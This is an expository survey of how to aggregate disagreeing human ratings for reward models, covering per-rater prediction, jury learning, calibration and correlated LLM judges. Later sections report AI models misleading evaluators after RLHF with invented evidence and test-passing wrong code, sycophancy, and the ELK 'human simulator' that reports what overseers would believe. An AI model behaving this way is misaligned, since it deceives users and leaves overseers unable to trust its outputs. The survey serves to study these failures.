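A chatbot also answers one person at a time. If its developer knows only that 70% of users prefer short answers, the best single policy is to give everyone short answers, and 30% of users get the kind they like less. A developer who can tell the two groups apart can satisfy both. Similarly, a company that sends each doubtful item to one reviewer must accept that reviewer's decision, whatever the other reviewers would have said.

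Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) add in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* that many systems must turn a probability into one action, such as removing a comment from a website or leaving it up. A model that reproduces every split exactly would get a perfect score for its probabilities, but many users could still object to the website's decision. Gordon and colleagues therefore ask what each person would think of that decision.

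People's impressions of a classifier depend on more than its accuracy against a single set of labels. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022) showed 225 participants the output of invented classifiers that sorted sentences by whether the writer was shopping for a laptop or a jacket. Three of the classifiers were 73% accurate, but one made its mistakes on easy sentences, one on difficult sentences, and one on sentences that could be about either product, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one". Mistakes lowered perceived accuracy less when the sentences were harder for people to classify. Even a classifier with no mistakes seemed less accurate when some of the sentences were ambiguous. The participants lacked information and weren't defending opposing values, so the study is only indirect evidence about contested judgments such as toxicity.

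### Rescoring classifiers against individuals

Gordon and colleagues calculated how classifiers would score if each person's own opinion counted as the right answer for that person. Scoring against every recorded vote would be simple, but some votes are slips. They try instead to recover each rater's primary label, meaning the one he or she would give most often after judging the same item many times, attentively and with no memory of earlier answers. (Variation within one rater may be more than error, but the method treats it as noise.)

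They begin by estimating f, the probability that a vote differs from the rater's primary label. With two possible labels, a rater who judges the same item twice gives different answers when exactly one of the two votes is a slip. The rate of self-disagreement is therefore r = 2f(1 − f), which gives

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

A public dataset of 1.8 million comments from Jigsaw, the maker of Perspective, includes about 100,000 repeat ratings. Few raters rated any one comment often enough to estimate f for that rater and comment, so Gordon and colleagues pooled comments with similar vote shares. Among comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, raters contradicted themselves 29% of the time, so f is about 0.18.

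The next step removes the slips. If p is the recorded share of raters who called a comment toxic, the estimated share whose primary label is "toxic" is

p* = (p − f) / (1 − 2f)

Removing slips turns a vote of six to four into roughly 65% to 35%, because slips pull the recorded shares towards an even split. Gordon and colleagues report this example as 54% and 28% because they set aside the remaining 18% as slips, but the ratio is about the same. Finally, they draw ten labels per comment in the corrected proportions and compute the usual performance measures against those labels.

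They applied this to a predictor that always outputs the majority label, which is perfect by the ordinary standard:

| Task | Measure | Score against the majority label | Score against individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Credibility of news articles | Accuracy | 100% | 63% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 100% | 80% |
| Objects in pictures | Accuracy | 100% | 91% |
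| Meaning of a word in a sentence | Accuracy | 100% | 99.7% |

ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random non-toxic one, with ties counting as half, so guessing scores 0.50. A real toxicity model's ROC AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.73. The perfect predictor had a recall of 0.49 when each person's opinion was counted separately, which means that about half of all individual judgments that a comment is toxic concern comments that the majority label treats as acceptable.

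Gordon and colleagues describe the perfect predictor's results as the highest that any classifier could achieve. This is true of accuracy, because the majority label is the answer that most raters accept, but not of ROC AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks comments. Suppose that 40% of raters vote "toxic" on each comment in one half of a dataset, and none do on the other half. The majority label is "not toxic" for every comment, which gives a ROC AUC of 0.50, while a predictor that outputs the vote shares scores 0.81. A toxicity model that ranked contested comments well could therefore beat 0.73.

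The figures also depend on the method for estimating slips. Where a dataset has no repeat ratings, Gordon and colleagues use patterns across raters to predict each vote, and count the votes that don't fit as slips. On the toxicity data, the perfect predictor scores 0.81 with this method instead of 0.73. The credibility result relies on this method and on only 50 articles. In a check on 2,662 cases where someone had rated the same comment at least three times, the correction closed 27% of the gap to the ideal figure for accuracy and 36% for ROC AUC, so much of the noise probably remains.

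### A separate prediction for each rater

A system that gives everyone the same answer on a contested item will disappoint some people. To do better, it needs a forecast for each person.

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built such forecasts for 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen raters had judged whether posts were hate speech, with about three raters per post. The most obvious approach is to train a separate model on each rater's labels, but then each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Their preferred design shares most of the work:

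1. A language model converts the post into a list of 768 numbers.
2. Each rater has a small output layer of his or her own, which converts those numbers into the probability that this rater would call the post hateful.
3. During training, only the raters who labelled a post contribute to the loss on that post. Their labels adjust their own output layers and the shared language model.

The forecast for each rater therefore benefits from posts that only other raters labelled. Training took 22 minutes, compared with 21 for an ordinary model of the majority label and 158 for eighteen separate models. The shared design also predicted individual labels better than the separate models.

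Forecasts of individual votes can also improve forecasts of the majority. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues took a majority vote over the eighteen predicted labels and compared it with the recorded majority using the F1 score, which combines the share of hateful posts that a model finds with the share of its flagged posts that are hateful. The majority vote over predicted labels scored 59.5 out of 100, and the model trained directly on majority labels scored 57.3. The spread of the predicted votes also tracked real disagreement more closely than the majority-trained model's confidence did. But the design cannot predict the votes of a person who labelled nothing in training, because that person has no output layer.

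### Choosing a jury

Once a model can predict how individual raters will rate a comment, a developer can decide whose predictions to combine. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system for this using toxicity ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected. Their model combines separate numerical representations of the comment, the rater and the rater's demographic groups, much as a film recommendation service combines representations of films and viewers. It predicts the rating, from 0 to 4, that the rater would give the comment.

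The developer then specifies a jury, for example twelve seats with half for women and a third for Black raters. The system fills the seats with matching raters chosen at random from the dataset, predicts their ratings and takes the average. It repeats this with 100 different juries and reports the median result, so a few badly predicted raters have little influence. It can also search for the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse the decision.

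On comments that were not in the training data, the model's predictions for individuals were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gives everyone the same prediction. A version that used only group traits was off by 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from knowing the individual, which supports the sceptics of fixed demographic groups. Compared with the standard model, modelling individuals reduced the average error more for Black raters (from 1.12 to 0.65) than for Asian raters (from 0.83 to 0.62).

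Jury learning lets developers choose whose votes count. Because it predicts individual raters' votes, a developer can reweight the pool without collecting new data, whereas a model that predicts only the overall split is tied to the pool that supplied the votes. When moderators from Discord and Reddit designed juries, the sixteen usable ones included 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the original data. On average, the juries reversed 14% of a standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments about which raters disagreed more than usual. The comparison changed both the model and the jury, so some of those reversals may come from the model. A reversal also doesn't show that the new decision is better. Gordon and colleagues warn that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a platform might blame its jury for decisions that are its own responsibility.

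### PEBS: adjusting one reward model to each rater

Jury learning needs a specially built model. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026), short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, instead corrects an existing reward model, which takes fewer resources. The method accounts for differences in how people use a rating scale. One person might give most answers 80 out of 100 while another gives the same answers 50, and some people spread their ratings more widely than others.

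PEBS describes each rater with two numbers:

rating = slope × reward-model score + offset + noise

The offset records how generous the rater is, and the slope records how strongly his or her ratings respond to the model's score. An ordinary line fit gives a first estimate of both. With few ratings, those estimates are unreliable, so PEBS pulls each one towards the average for all raters. For the offset, the weight on the rater's own estimate is

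w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

where τ² measures how much offsets vary between raters, σ is the typical size of the noise, and n is the rater's number of ratings. On PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100, τ² is 115.7 and σ is 23.5. A rater with six ratings therefore gets a weight of

115.7 / (115.7 + 552.3/6) = 0.56

Suppose those six ratings suggest that the rater is 20 points more generous than average. PEBS gives them a weight of 0.56 and estimates a difference of 11 points. With 30 ratings, the weight would be 0.86 and the estimate 17 points. If the formula's assumptions hold, the typical error in the offset after six ratings is 7.2 points with this weighting, compared with 9.6 when relying only on the six ratings and 10.8 when using the population average.

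Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM raters, each with at least six ratings. On a 100-point scale, the typical error in predicting a new rating (the root mean squared error) fell only from 25.52 points with one line fitted to all raters to 23.33 with PEBS, a cut of 8.58%. Fitting each rater separately without shrinkage already cut the error by 7.02%, so shrinkage contributed only a small part of the improvement. In a harder test that held back whole conversations, PEBS cut the error by 5.88%.

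It matters a great deal that these are ratings and not votes. When a rater compares answers A and B, the same offset applies to both and cancels:

(slope × r_A + offset) − (slope × r_B + offset) = slope × (r_A − r_B)

Correcting the offset alone produced a 7.46% cut on PRISM, so most of the benefit disappears when the task is to choose between two answers. A positive slope can make a forecast more or less certain, but it can't change which answer comes out ahead. PEBS therefore can't predict that one rater will choose A and another B on the same pair, which a known-rater forecast has to do on an evenly split item. Raj proves this and accepts it as a limit of the method. The log loss on PRISM's pairs fell by 5.7% on average, but a minority of raters account for the gain, and the typical pair hardly changed. On MultiPref, where raters compare two answers on a five-point scale, the error fell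 by only 0.47%.

### Few votes per rater

Most datasets contain many raters who each judge only a few items, which makes it hard to learn how any one rater judges. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had this problem with a dataset of Reddit posts that 82 raters had labelled for emotions. Their model beat an ordinary one at predicting the majority label for only two of six emotions. When they kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels, it did better on four of the six, though the ranges of the results still overlapped. Raters chose "fear" only 1.6% of the time, so even 1,000 labels from one rater would include only about 16 examples of it.

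Simpler models of each rater need less data. PEBS estimates two numbers per person and begins to beat the population line at five ratings, though it does worse at about three. The same idea works for votes. Suppose a known rater has picked the longer answer on nine of ten items, while the pool picks it 70% of the time. If the developer gives the pool's rate the weight of ten votes, the forecast is (9 + 7)/20 = 0.80. If the rater had picked the longer answer on 90 of 100 items, the forecast would be 0.88. For a user with no record, the forecast is the pool's split, 70%. A shortage of votes is therefore a reason to keep the forecast close to the split, but the rater's vote is still a well-defined target.

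Pulling every estimate towards the average helps typical raters most and disadvantages unusual ones. PEBS made predictions worse for 28% of PRISM's raters, and Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters when unusual opinions matter to the decision.

Developers can also group raters who tend to agree. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, measure how often each pair of raters gives the same label to the same items, sort the raters into a few clusters, usually three, and train on one combined label per cluster. In their Nigerian Pidgin data, one rater supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676, so a model of the less active rater had little training data. When they trained separate models and combined their predictions by vote, the cluster models beat the individual-rater models on 11 of 15 datasets. These tests counted the majority label as correct, so they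 show that clusters can help to predict a majority, but not whether they predict any particular person's vote.

### Privacy and flattery

To predict how somebody will vote, a developer has to keep a record of that person's past votes. Jury learning also uses traits such as race, politics and religion. Gordon and colleagues warn that attackers might recover this information, or match it with other records to identify people, and they suggest telling raters about the risk before they take part. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues similarly worry that when a small group of raters works on a sensitive task, someone might link a model of a rater's hateful or tolerant judgments to the real person.

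Removing names protects privacy only partly, because a long voting record can be distinctive enough to identify someone. Differential privacy adds enough randomness to hide any one person's contribution to a shared model, but a forecast for a known rater depends on that contribution. A better compromise may be to train the shared model on many people's votes and keep the personal adjustment on the user's device. For a method like PEBS, that adjustment is only two numbers.

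Flattery is a harder problem. The known rater on the tax item chooses the long, polished answer 90% of the time, though the specialist gives it only a 15% chance of being better. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, replacing the pool's 0.70 with this rater's 0.90 raises the reward for that answer from 0.85 to 2.2. A chatbot trained on each user's votes would learn that user's weaknesses, including a liking for praise or for agreement with mistaken beliefs. Training on the pool's split would dilute weaknesses specific to one person but keep common ones, such as the Anthropic crowdworkers' tendency to choose replies with dead links.

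PEBS largely avoids the problem because it doesn't change which of two answers ranks higher for any user, but for the same reason it can't serve users with opposite tastes. More flexible methods can do both good and harm. A defender of the target could reply that the forecast of 0.90 is accurate and that the mistake is using it as a reward. An accurate forecast could even help a developer find flattery by identifying answers that a user would like and a specialist would reject. That justifies predicting individual votes, but the defender has to give up the claim that a chatbot should always try to win them. The user who chose the polished tax answer would presumably choose differently after learning of its error, and a forecast of the original vote doesn't account for that.

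## The view that the target is the verdict of ideal judgment

People who ask a chatbot about a tax rule usually want the right answer, even if other people prefer another. On this view, a reward model's probability should be the chance that A would win under ideal judgment, like the specialist's 0.15 on the tax item. A chatbot trained on the pool's 0.70 or the known rater's 0.90 would learn to give the answer that is probably worse.

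The argument gets stronger as AI systems do more work that raters cannot easily check. Few people can tell in ten minutes whether a long program handles every input, though most can quickly decide whether a wedding toast is funny. A model that fits raters' votes well also reproduces their mistakes.

### What "ideal" could mean

The oldest version of the view assumes that every item has a true label that nobody sees directly, and that votes are noisy measurements of it. The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the classic method for recovering such labels in 1979. It starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority votes, and uses it to estimate each rater's error rate. It then uses the error rates to recalculate the probability of each label, which gives accurate raters more influence, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Suppose four raters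 who are right 60% of the time choose A, and one who is right 95% of the time chooses B. If their errors are independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand, B has a 79% chance of being correct.

A second version defines the verdict as the correct application of a written standard. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls this prescriptive annotation. A social media company, for example, needs labels that follow its content policy, whatever its raters personally think of a post. Disagreement then means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear. In descriptive annotation, researchers ask for the raters' own views, and disagreement may be what they want to learn about.

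To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 raters. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
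| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Asking raters to apply criteria made no difference until the criteria were detailed. The high agreement in the last group shows that raters can follow a common standard, but not that the standard is a good one, since different guidelines might have produced as much agreement on different labels.

In the third version, the target is what people would conclude after learning the relevant facts, taking as long as they need and hearing the best arguments on each side, perhaps in a debate. Whether real discussions bring people closer to such a conclusion is a separate, empirical question. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) use a similar, more practical idea in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They call what a developer truly wants a model to achieve the "oracle reward", and say that establishing it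 usually requires expert evaluators, often several, working without time limits. That makes it too expensive for large-scale training.

### A share of votes is not a chance of being right

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, object to treating the distribution of people's answers as a distribution over the facts. Drawing on a 2022 survey of American adults, they imagine a language model that, when asked about the shape of the Earth, answers "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% of the time and "not sure" the rest of the time. The model would match the population, but the scientific evidence available to it does not justify giving a flat Earth a 10% chance. In conversation, one user in ten would read a confident statement that the Earth is flat and learn nothing about the other opinions. They prefer a single answer that reports how opinion is divided and mentions the evidence.

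Wagner and Abend accuse Baan and colleagues of confusing, in their 2022 paper on human disagreement, the share of raters who choose a label with the probability that the label is correct. The charge is fair against anyone who reads 0.70 as a 70% chance that A is the better answer. It is weaker against someone who wants to know the share for its own sake. Wagner and Abend also acknowledge that Baan and colleagues' later work distinguishes the share from the probability.

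Votes can still be evidence about the verdict, and how strong that evidence is depends on how accurate the raters are. If each rater is right with probability r, and their errors are independent, then

odds that A is correct = prior odds × (r / (1 − r))^(votes for A − votes for B)

Suppose that seven of ten raters choose A and that the prior odds are even. Only the lead matters, which is four votes:

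- If each rater is right 70% of the time, the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, and A is correct with probability 0.97.
- If each is right 50% of the time, the votes are coin tosses and the probability stays at 0.50.
- If each is right 30% of the time, the probability is 0.03, because the choice of people who are usually wrong counts against A.

The split is 70/30 every time. The prior matters too. If B had been a nine-to-one favourite before the vote, seven out of ten votes for A, from raters who are right 70% of the time, would raise A's chance only to 0.77.

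The accuracy in the formula has to be the raters' accuracy on items of this kind. People who are right about 70% of everyday questions might be right about only 30% of those where a polished answer hides an error. The votes alone are not enough to determine which figure applies, because reversing every true label and swapping each rater's accuracy with their error rate would leave the probability of the votes unchanged. Dawid and Skene's method therefore also needs either an assumption that raters mostly do better than chance or some items with known answers.

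### Shared mistakes

Ten votes count as ten pieces of evidence only if the raters err independently. Suppose that 80% of items are ordinary, and raters are right about them 80% of the time. The other 20% are traps, where a polished style, for example, misleads most people, and raters are right only 30% of the time. Their average accuracy is still 70%. But seven votes out of ten for A give it a 0.75 chance of being correct, instead of the 0.97 it would have if raters erred independently, because raters also tend to cast about seven votes for A on a trap where B is correct.

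More votes can make the error larger. With 70 of 100 votes for A, the formula for independent raters makes A practically certain, but in the example with traps, A's chance of being correct falls to 0.19. An ordinary item typically produces 80 votes for the correct answer and a trap produces 70 for the wrong one, so a 70/30 split looks more like a trap. Real items do not fall into just two kinds, and other assumptions would change the figure. Still, 0.19 is close to the specialist's 0.15 on the tax item, and it assumes raters who are right 70% of the time overall.

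A standard formula from survey statistics expresses the loss as a number of effective votes. If k people vote and φ is the average correlation between two people's errors, then

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

In the example with traps, φ is 0.19, so ten votes are worth about 3.7 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine LLM judges, which are language models prompted to do a rater's job. Kohli tested the judges, which came from seven developers, on ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human votes per item. On the MNLI part of the dataset, the correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of equally correlated judges would be worth only 2.6.

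If the judges had erred independently, a majority vote among them should have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 72% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, instead of the 99.99% expected under independence. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a simple majority, at 70.7%. It cannot detect a mistake that most judges share, and a judge who avoids the mistake can look unreliable for disagreeing with the others.

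Human raters appear to be more independent than LLM judges. Kohli estimates that ten of them provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the part of ChaosNLI. That estimate is probably too generous here, because Kohli counts a vote as an error when it differs from the majority of the 100 human votes, so a mistake that most people make is treated as correct. The result for LLM judges doesn't depend on this choice, since they provided only 2.0 effective votes on RewardBench, a dataset that specifies the better answer in each pair of chatbot answers. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may make different mistakes.

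### Tests on 39 human datasets

Vote shares should understate the majority's chance of being right when errors are independent, and formulas that assume independence should overstate it when errors are shared. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) found both problems in real data. It used 39 datasets with several human votes and a reference label for each item, combined the votes in various ways, and checked how often the winning label matched the reference. Vote shares were underconfident, so labels that won with 70% of votes, for instance, tended to be right more than 70% of the time. Methods that model the raters were overconfident.

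These methods included Dawid and Skene's, GLAD (which also estimates how difficult each item is) and CrowdFM, a neural network trained on synthetic votes. Average expected calibration errors, in percentage points, were similar before correction:

| Method | Uncorrected | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the vote | 12.0 | 10.6 |
| Dawid and Skene | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| GLAD | 13.7 | 6.1 |
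| CrowdFM | 12.5 | 4.3 |

Temperature scaling helped the methods that model raters far more than it helped the share of the vote. Singer and colleagues got a better result for the vote share by averaging it with Dawid and Skene's probabilities before scaling, which lowered the error to 8.5. All these corrections require items with known labels, so they cannot add information about the truth that the developer doesn't already have.

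A method that applies Bayes' rule with the correct model of how raters vote gives calibrated probabilities, however many raters there are. The 0.97 above is an example, provided the raters are independent and right 70% of the time.

The other part is a theorem about weighted votes, where a label's probability is the total weight of the raters who chose it. Singer and colleagues assume that raters vote independently given the true label, that no small group keeps a large share of the weight as the crowd grows, and that the vote converges to a different limit for each true label. Under these conditions, the calibration error shrinks to zero if and only if the crowd's weighted average accuracy approaches 100% for every label.

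The share of raters who choose an answer can differ from the probability that the answer is correct. If a very large crowd of raters who are right 70% of the time chooses between A and B, A's share settles at 0.70 when A is correct and at 0.30 when B is correct. The majority is therefore always right, but its vote share, read as a probability of being correct, is 30 points too low, and the gap would close only if the raters never erred.

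The theorem doesn't cover traps, because it assumes that the vote has the same limit for all items with the same true label. Singer and colleagues list the independence assumption among the limitations of their analysis. Shared errors are a natural explanation for the overconfidence of methods like Dawid and Skene's, but the experiments did not isolate the cause. Some of the 39 datasets cover toxicity and sentiment, where any reference label is another human judgment, so a good score on those items means agreement with a chosen authority.

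### Human simulators and direct translators

Training on human answers may not ensure that even a very capable model learns to report the truth, even though that is usually what people are trying to say. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains why.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show if an AI system takes certain actions. In the running example, the system guards a diamond. The developer adds a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The developer trains the reporter on answers that people give in simple cases they understand.

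Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. The direct translator reports what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond, while the human simulator gives the answer a person watching the video would give. Their answers match as long as people can judge the cases correctly. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing picture in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. Nothing in the training data favours the direct translator, even if the predictor's internal state represents the theft.

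Extra incentives during training may not help. The human simulator's answers depend only on what a person could see, so one proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe how a reporter could defeat this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a human observer would consider possible. Its answers would then vary more without being more truthful. Where simulating a human is much simpler than translating, this strategy is also simpler than translating.

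The distinction also applies to reward models. A model that outputs 0.70 on the tax item is a good human simulator, while a direct translator would output something nearer 0.15. On items that raters judge correctly, the two would usually rank the answers the same way, so a high score on those items cannot distinguish them. The argument shows that training on votes permits a human simulator, but experiments are needed to find out how often it produces one.

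### Approval and correctness come apart

In the best-known experiment of this kind, now two years old, Wen and colleagues compared small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. They compared the readers' judgments with labels from untimed readers, and the students' judgments with the results of a full set of automatic tests.

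Training made people approve the outputs more often while correctness hardly changed:

| Task and reward used in training | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | Approval of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | +23.5 points |
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | +24.1 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | +18.3 points |

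After training, the story model often supported wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed evaluators' tests but failed on other inputs.

Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code behind it. They found that the setup cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward models never received the story. The model could therefore gain reward only by sounding right, because it had no way to be right. When they gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information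 deliberately, though their paper had not mentioned this.

The rerun covered only the story questions with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval can create an incentive to mislead. But a reward model that could check an argument against the story rewarded correct answers. This result suggests that votes may stay close to verdicts when the evaluator has the relevant evidence, and that the danger is greatest when the evaluator lacks it.

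Evaluators often have the evidence and still reward agreement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Corrections scored higher on most questions, but the agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40%. Optimising harder for the score, by keeping the highest-scoring of a larger number of replies, increased agreement on the questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the rest.

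Shapira and colleagues trace the reward model's preference for agreement to the raters' votes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this preference depends on the average log-odds that the agreeing reply beats the correcting one. Suppose the agreeing reply wins 60% of votes on nine pairs and 1% on a tenth. It wins most pairs, but its average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward model scores the correcting reply higher on average. Raters can therefore mildly prefer agreement in most cases without producing a sycophantic reward, if they reject it strongly enough in a few bad cases.

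OpenAI encountered the problem in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began to withdraw the update three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

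Users in a small trial liked the new version, and the automatic evaluations looked good, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' ratings and later called the decision wrong. Because several changes went in at once, the case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. Still, OpenAI rejected an accurate reading of its users' preferences, which makes sense only if it was aiming at something other than their votes.

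### Items with no verdict, or several

One objection to this view is that some items, such as the choice between a funny and a sentimental wedding toast, have no right answer. Further reflection might not change any rater's judgment. If there is no verdict, a probability for it has nothing to be calibrated against, and even an output of 0.50 would wrongly imply that an answer exists.

Defenders can limit the claim to items where a verdict exists. The limited claim still applies to many requests that involve taste, because they also involve facts. A toast that gets the couple's names wrong is worse in either style. A developer can also create a verdict by adopting a written standard, such as a rule that toasts should be under two minutes. That verdict reflects the developer's decision, though, and people who dislike it are not making a mistake about toasts. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage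 in written guidelines because they make such decisions visible, so others can challenge them. They also warn that choosing a standard can mean disregarding minority views.

Idealizations that give different verdicts on the same item are harder to deal with. On the tax item, A might be better under a standard that rewards thorough answers, and B better under the law. A panel of accountants and a group of well-informed users might also disagree about whether a small error matters more than a clear explanation. Even one written rule can lead to two results. For *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote simple rules for office clothing, school meals, apartment pets and online comments. Each rule banned three features, such as high sugar content. Some participants saw the rule and decided whether an item broke it. Others did not see the rule and only reported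 which features were present, and the researchers counted any banned feature as a violation.

The feature reports produced more violations than the other method for all four codes, with 2,000 items per code and 20 people per item under each method. The average difference was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. Telling people the purpose of the feature reports, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the difference. If applying a rule were just a matter of finding the facts, both methods should have produced the same labels.

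People who know they are enforcing a rule may become too lenient. Or they may be right to overlook a technical breach, and the mechanical method may be too strict. We cannot tell from the data which explanation is right, because the answer depends on what counts as applying the rule correctly. A developer who chooses ideal judgment as the target has to specify what makes a judgment ideal, just as a developer who predicts how people's judgments split has to specify which people.

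### Checking forecasts of a verdict that is rarely seen

Nobody observes what a perfectly informed and tireless judge would conclude, so developers have to use proxies. The best ones come from tasks with an independent check, such as a program's tests or proof-checking software. Shapira and colleagues observe that if a reward based on such a check favours wrong answers, the developer has specified the check badly, whereas a reward learned from votes may favour wrong answers because raters do.

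Even a good check can be incomplete. In Wen and colleagues' study, programs earned their reward by passing the two easiest of an average of 34 tests per problem, and many that passed both were still wrong. Checkable tasks also differ from tasks that can't be checked, so a reward model that is well calibrated on arithmetic might be badly calibrated on tax advice, where, unlike in arithmetic, the polish of an answer makes a difference.

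Expert panels approximate ideal judgment better than ordinary raters on questions of law or medicine, because experts have more information and more time. For the story questions that Wen and colleagues used, three to five readers without time limits determined the correct answers. Experts have no special standing on questions such as how good a wedding toast is. They are also still human raters with their own shared mistakes, and adding more experts from the same school may contribute few effective votes.

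A forecast can be tested without a verdict on every item. A developer could draw a random sample of the tax items where the reward model outputs 0.70, and ask specialists to check them without seeing the votes or the scores. If the specialists are sometimes wrong, the developer can allow for it. Suppose A is really better on 15% of these items and a specialist judges any item correctly 90% of the time. The specialist would then prefer A on 22% of them:

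0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.22

If A were better on 70% of the items, as the model's output would imply under this reading, 66% of the verdicts would favor A. In a sample of 30 items, that would mean about 20 verdicts for A rather than about 7. A few days of a specialist's time would therefore be enough to detect an error of this size, though telling a forecast of 0.70 from one of 0.65 would require a much larger sample.

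## What one, two or many votes per item can reveal

Many preference datasets contain only one vote per item. A developer can use them to check whether a reward model's probabilities are right on average, but not whether each probability matches how people would split on that item.

In the divided world, raters split 50/50 between A and B on every item. In the unanimous world, they all choose A on half of the items and all choose B on the rest. A reward model that outputs 0.50 for every item is calibrated in both worlds, because A gets half of the votes overall. Its output matches the split on every item in the divided world but is off by 50 percentage points on every item in the unanimous world.

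With one vote per item, both worlds produce about as many votes for A as for B, and the model's Brier score is 0.25 in both. A million more items with one vote each would not distinguish them. The developer can tell the worlds apart only if the items differ in some visible way that predicts the votes. If A wins in the unanimous world whenever it is the shorter answer, a better model could learn this and reach a Brier score of zero. But if a model stops improving at 0.25, the developer doesn't know whether there is nothing left to learn or the model has missed a pattern.

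A second vote on each item distinguishes the divided world from the unanimous one. Two randomly chosen raters disagree on half of the items in the divided world and on none in the unanimous world. Ten items would usually be enough, because in the divided world all ten pairs of raters would agree only about once in a thousand tries.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same problem with an X-ray example. A model gives a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast. The scan may be ambiguous, or the model may be unable to distinguish scans that clearly call for a cast from scans that clearly don't. Second opinions from independent doctors would show which explanation is right.

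Most real cases lie between these extremes, and the rate of disagreement shows how far. Two random raters disagree on an item with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the share who choose A. Among items that all receive a calibrated forecast q,

variance of p = q(1 − q) − ½ × (share of items on which two raters disagree)

In an earlier example, the forecast was 0.70 for every item, but half the items split 90/10 and half split 50/50. Two raters disagree on 18% of the 90/10 items and 50% of the 50/50 items, or 34% overall. The variance of the splits across items is 0.21 − 0.17 = 0.04, and its square root, 0.20, is the size of the forecast's error on each item. If every item had split 70/30, the raters would have disagreed 42% of the time and the variance would have been zero.

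### Predicting pairs of votes

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a training method. The model predicts two raters' votes on the same item and can use one vote to predict the other. The paper compares this to a student peeking at a classmate's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know it. If the model's forecast already matches how raters split on the item, the first vote adds no information about the second, but otherwise it should change the forecast.

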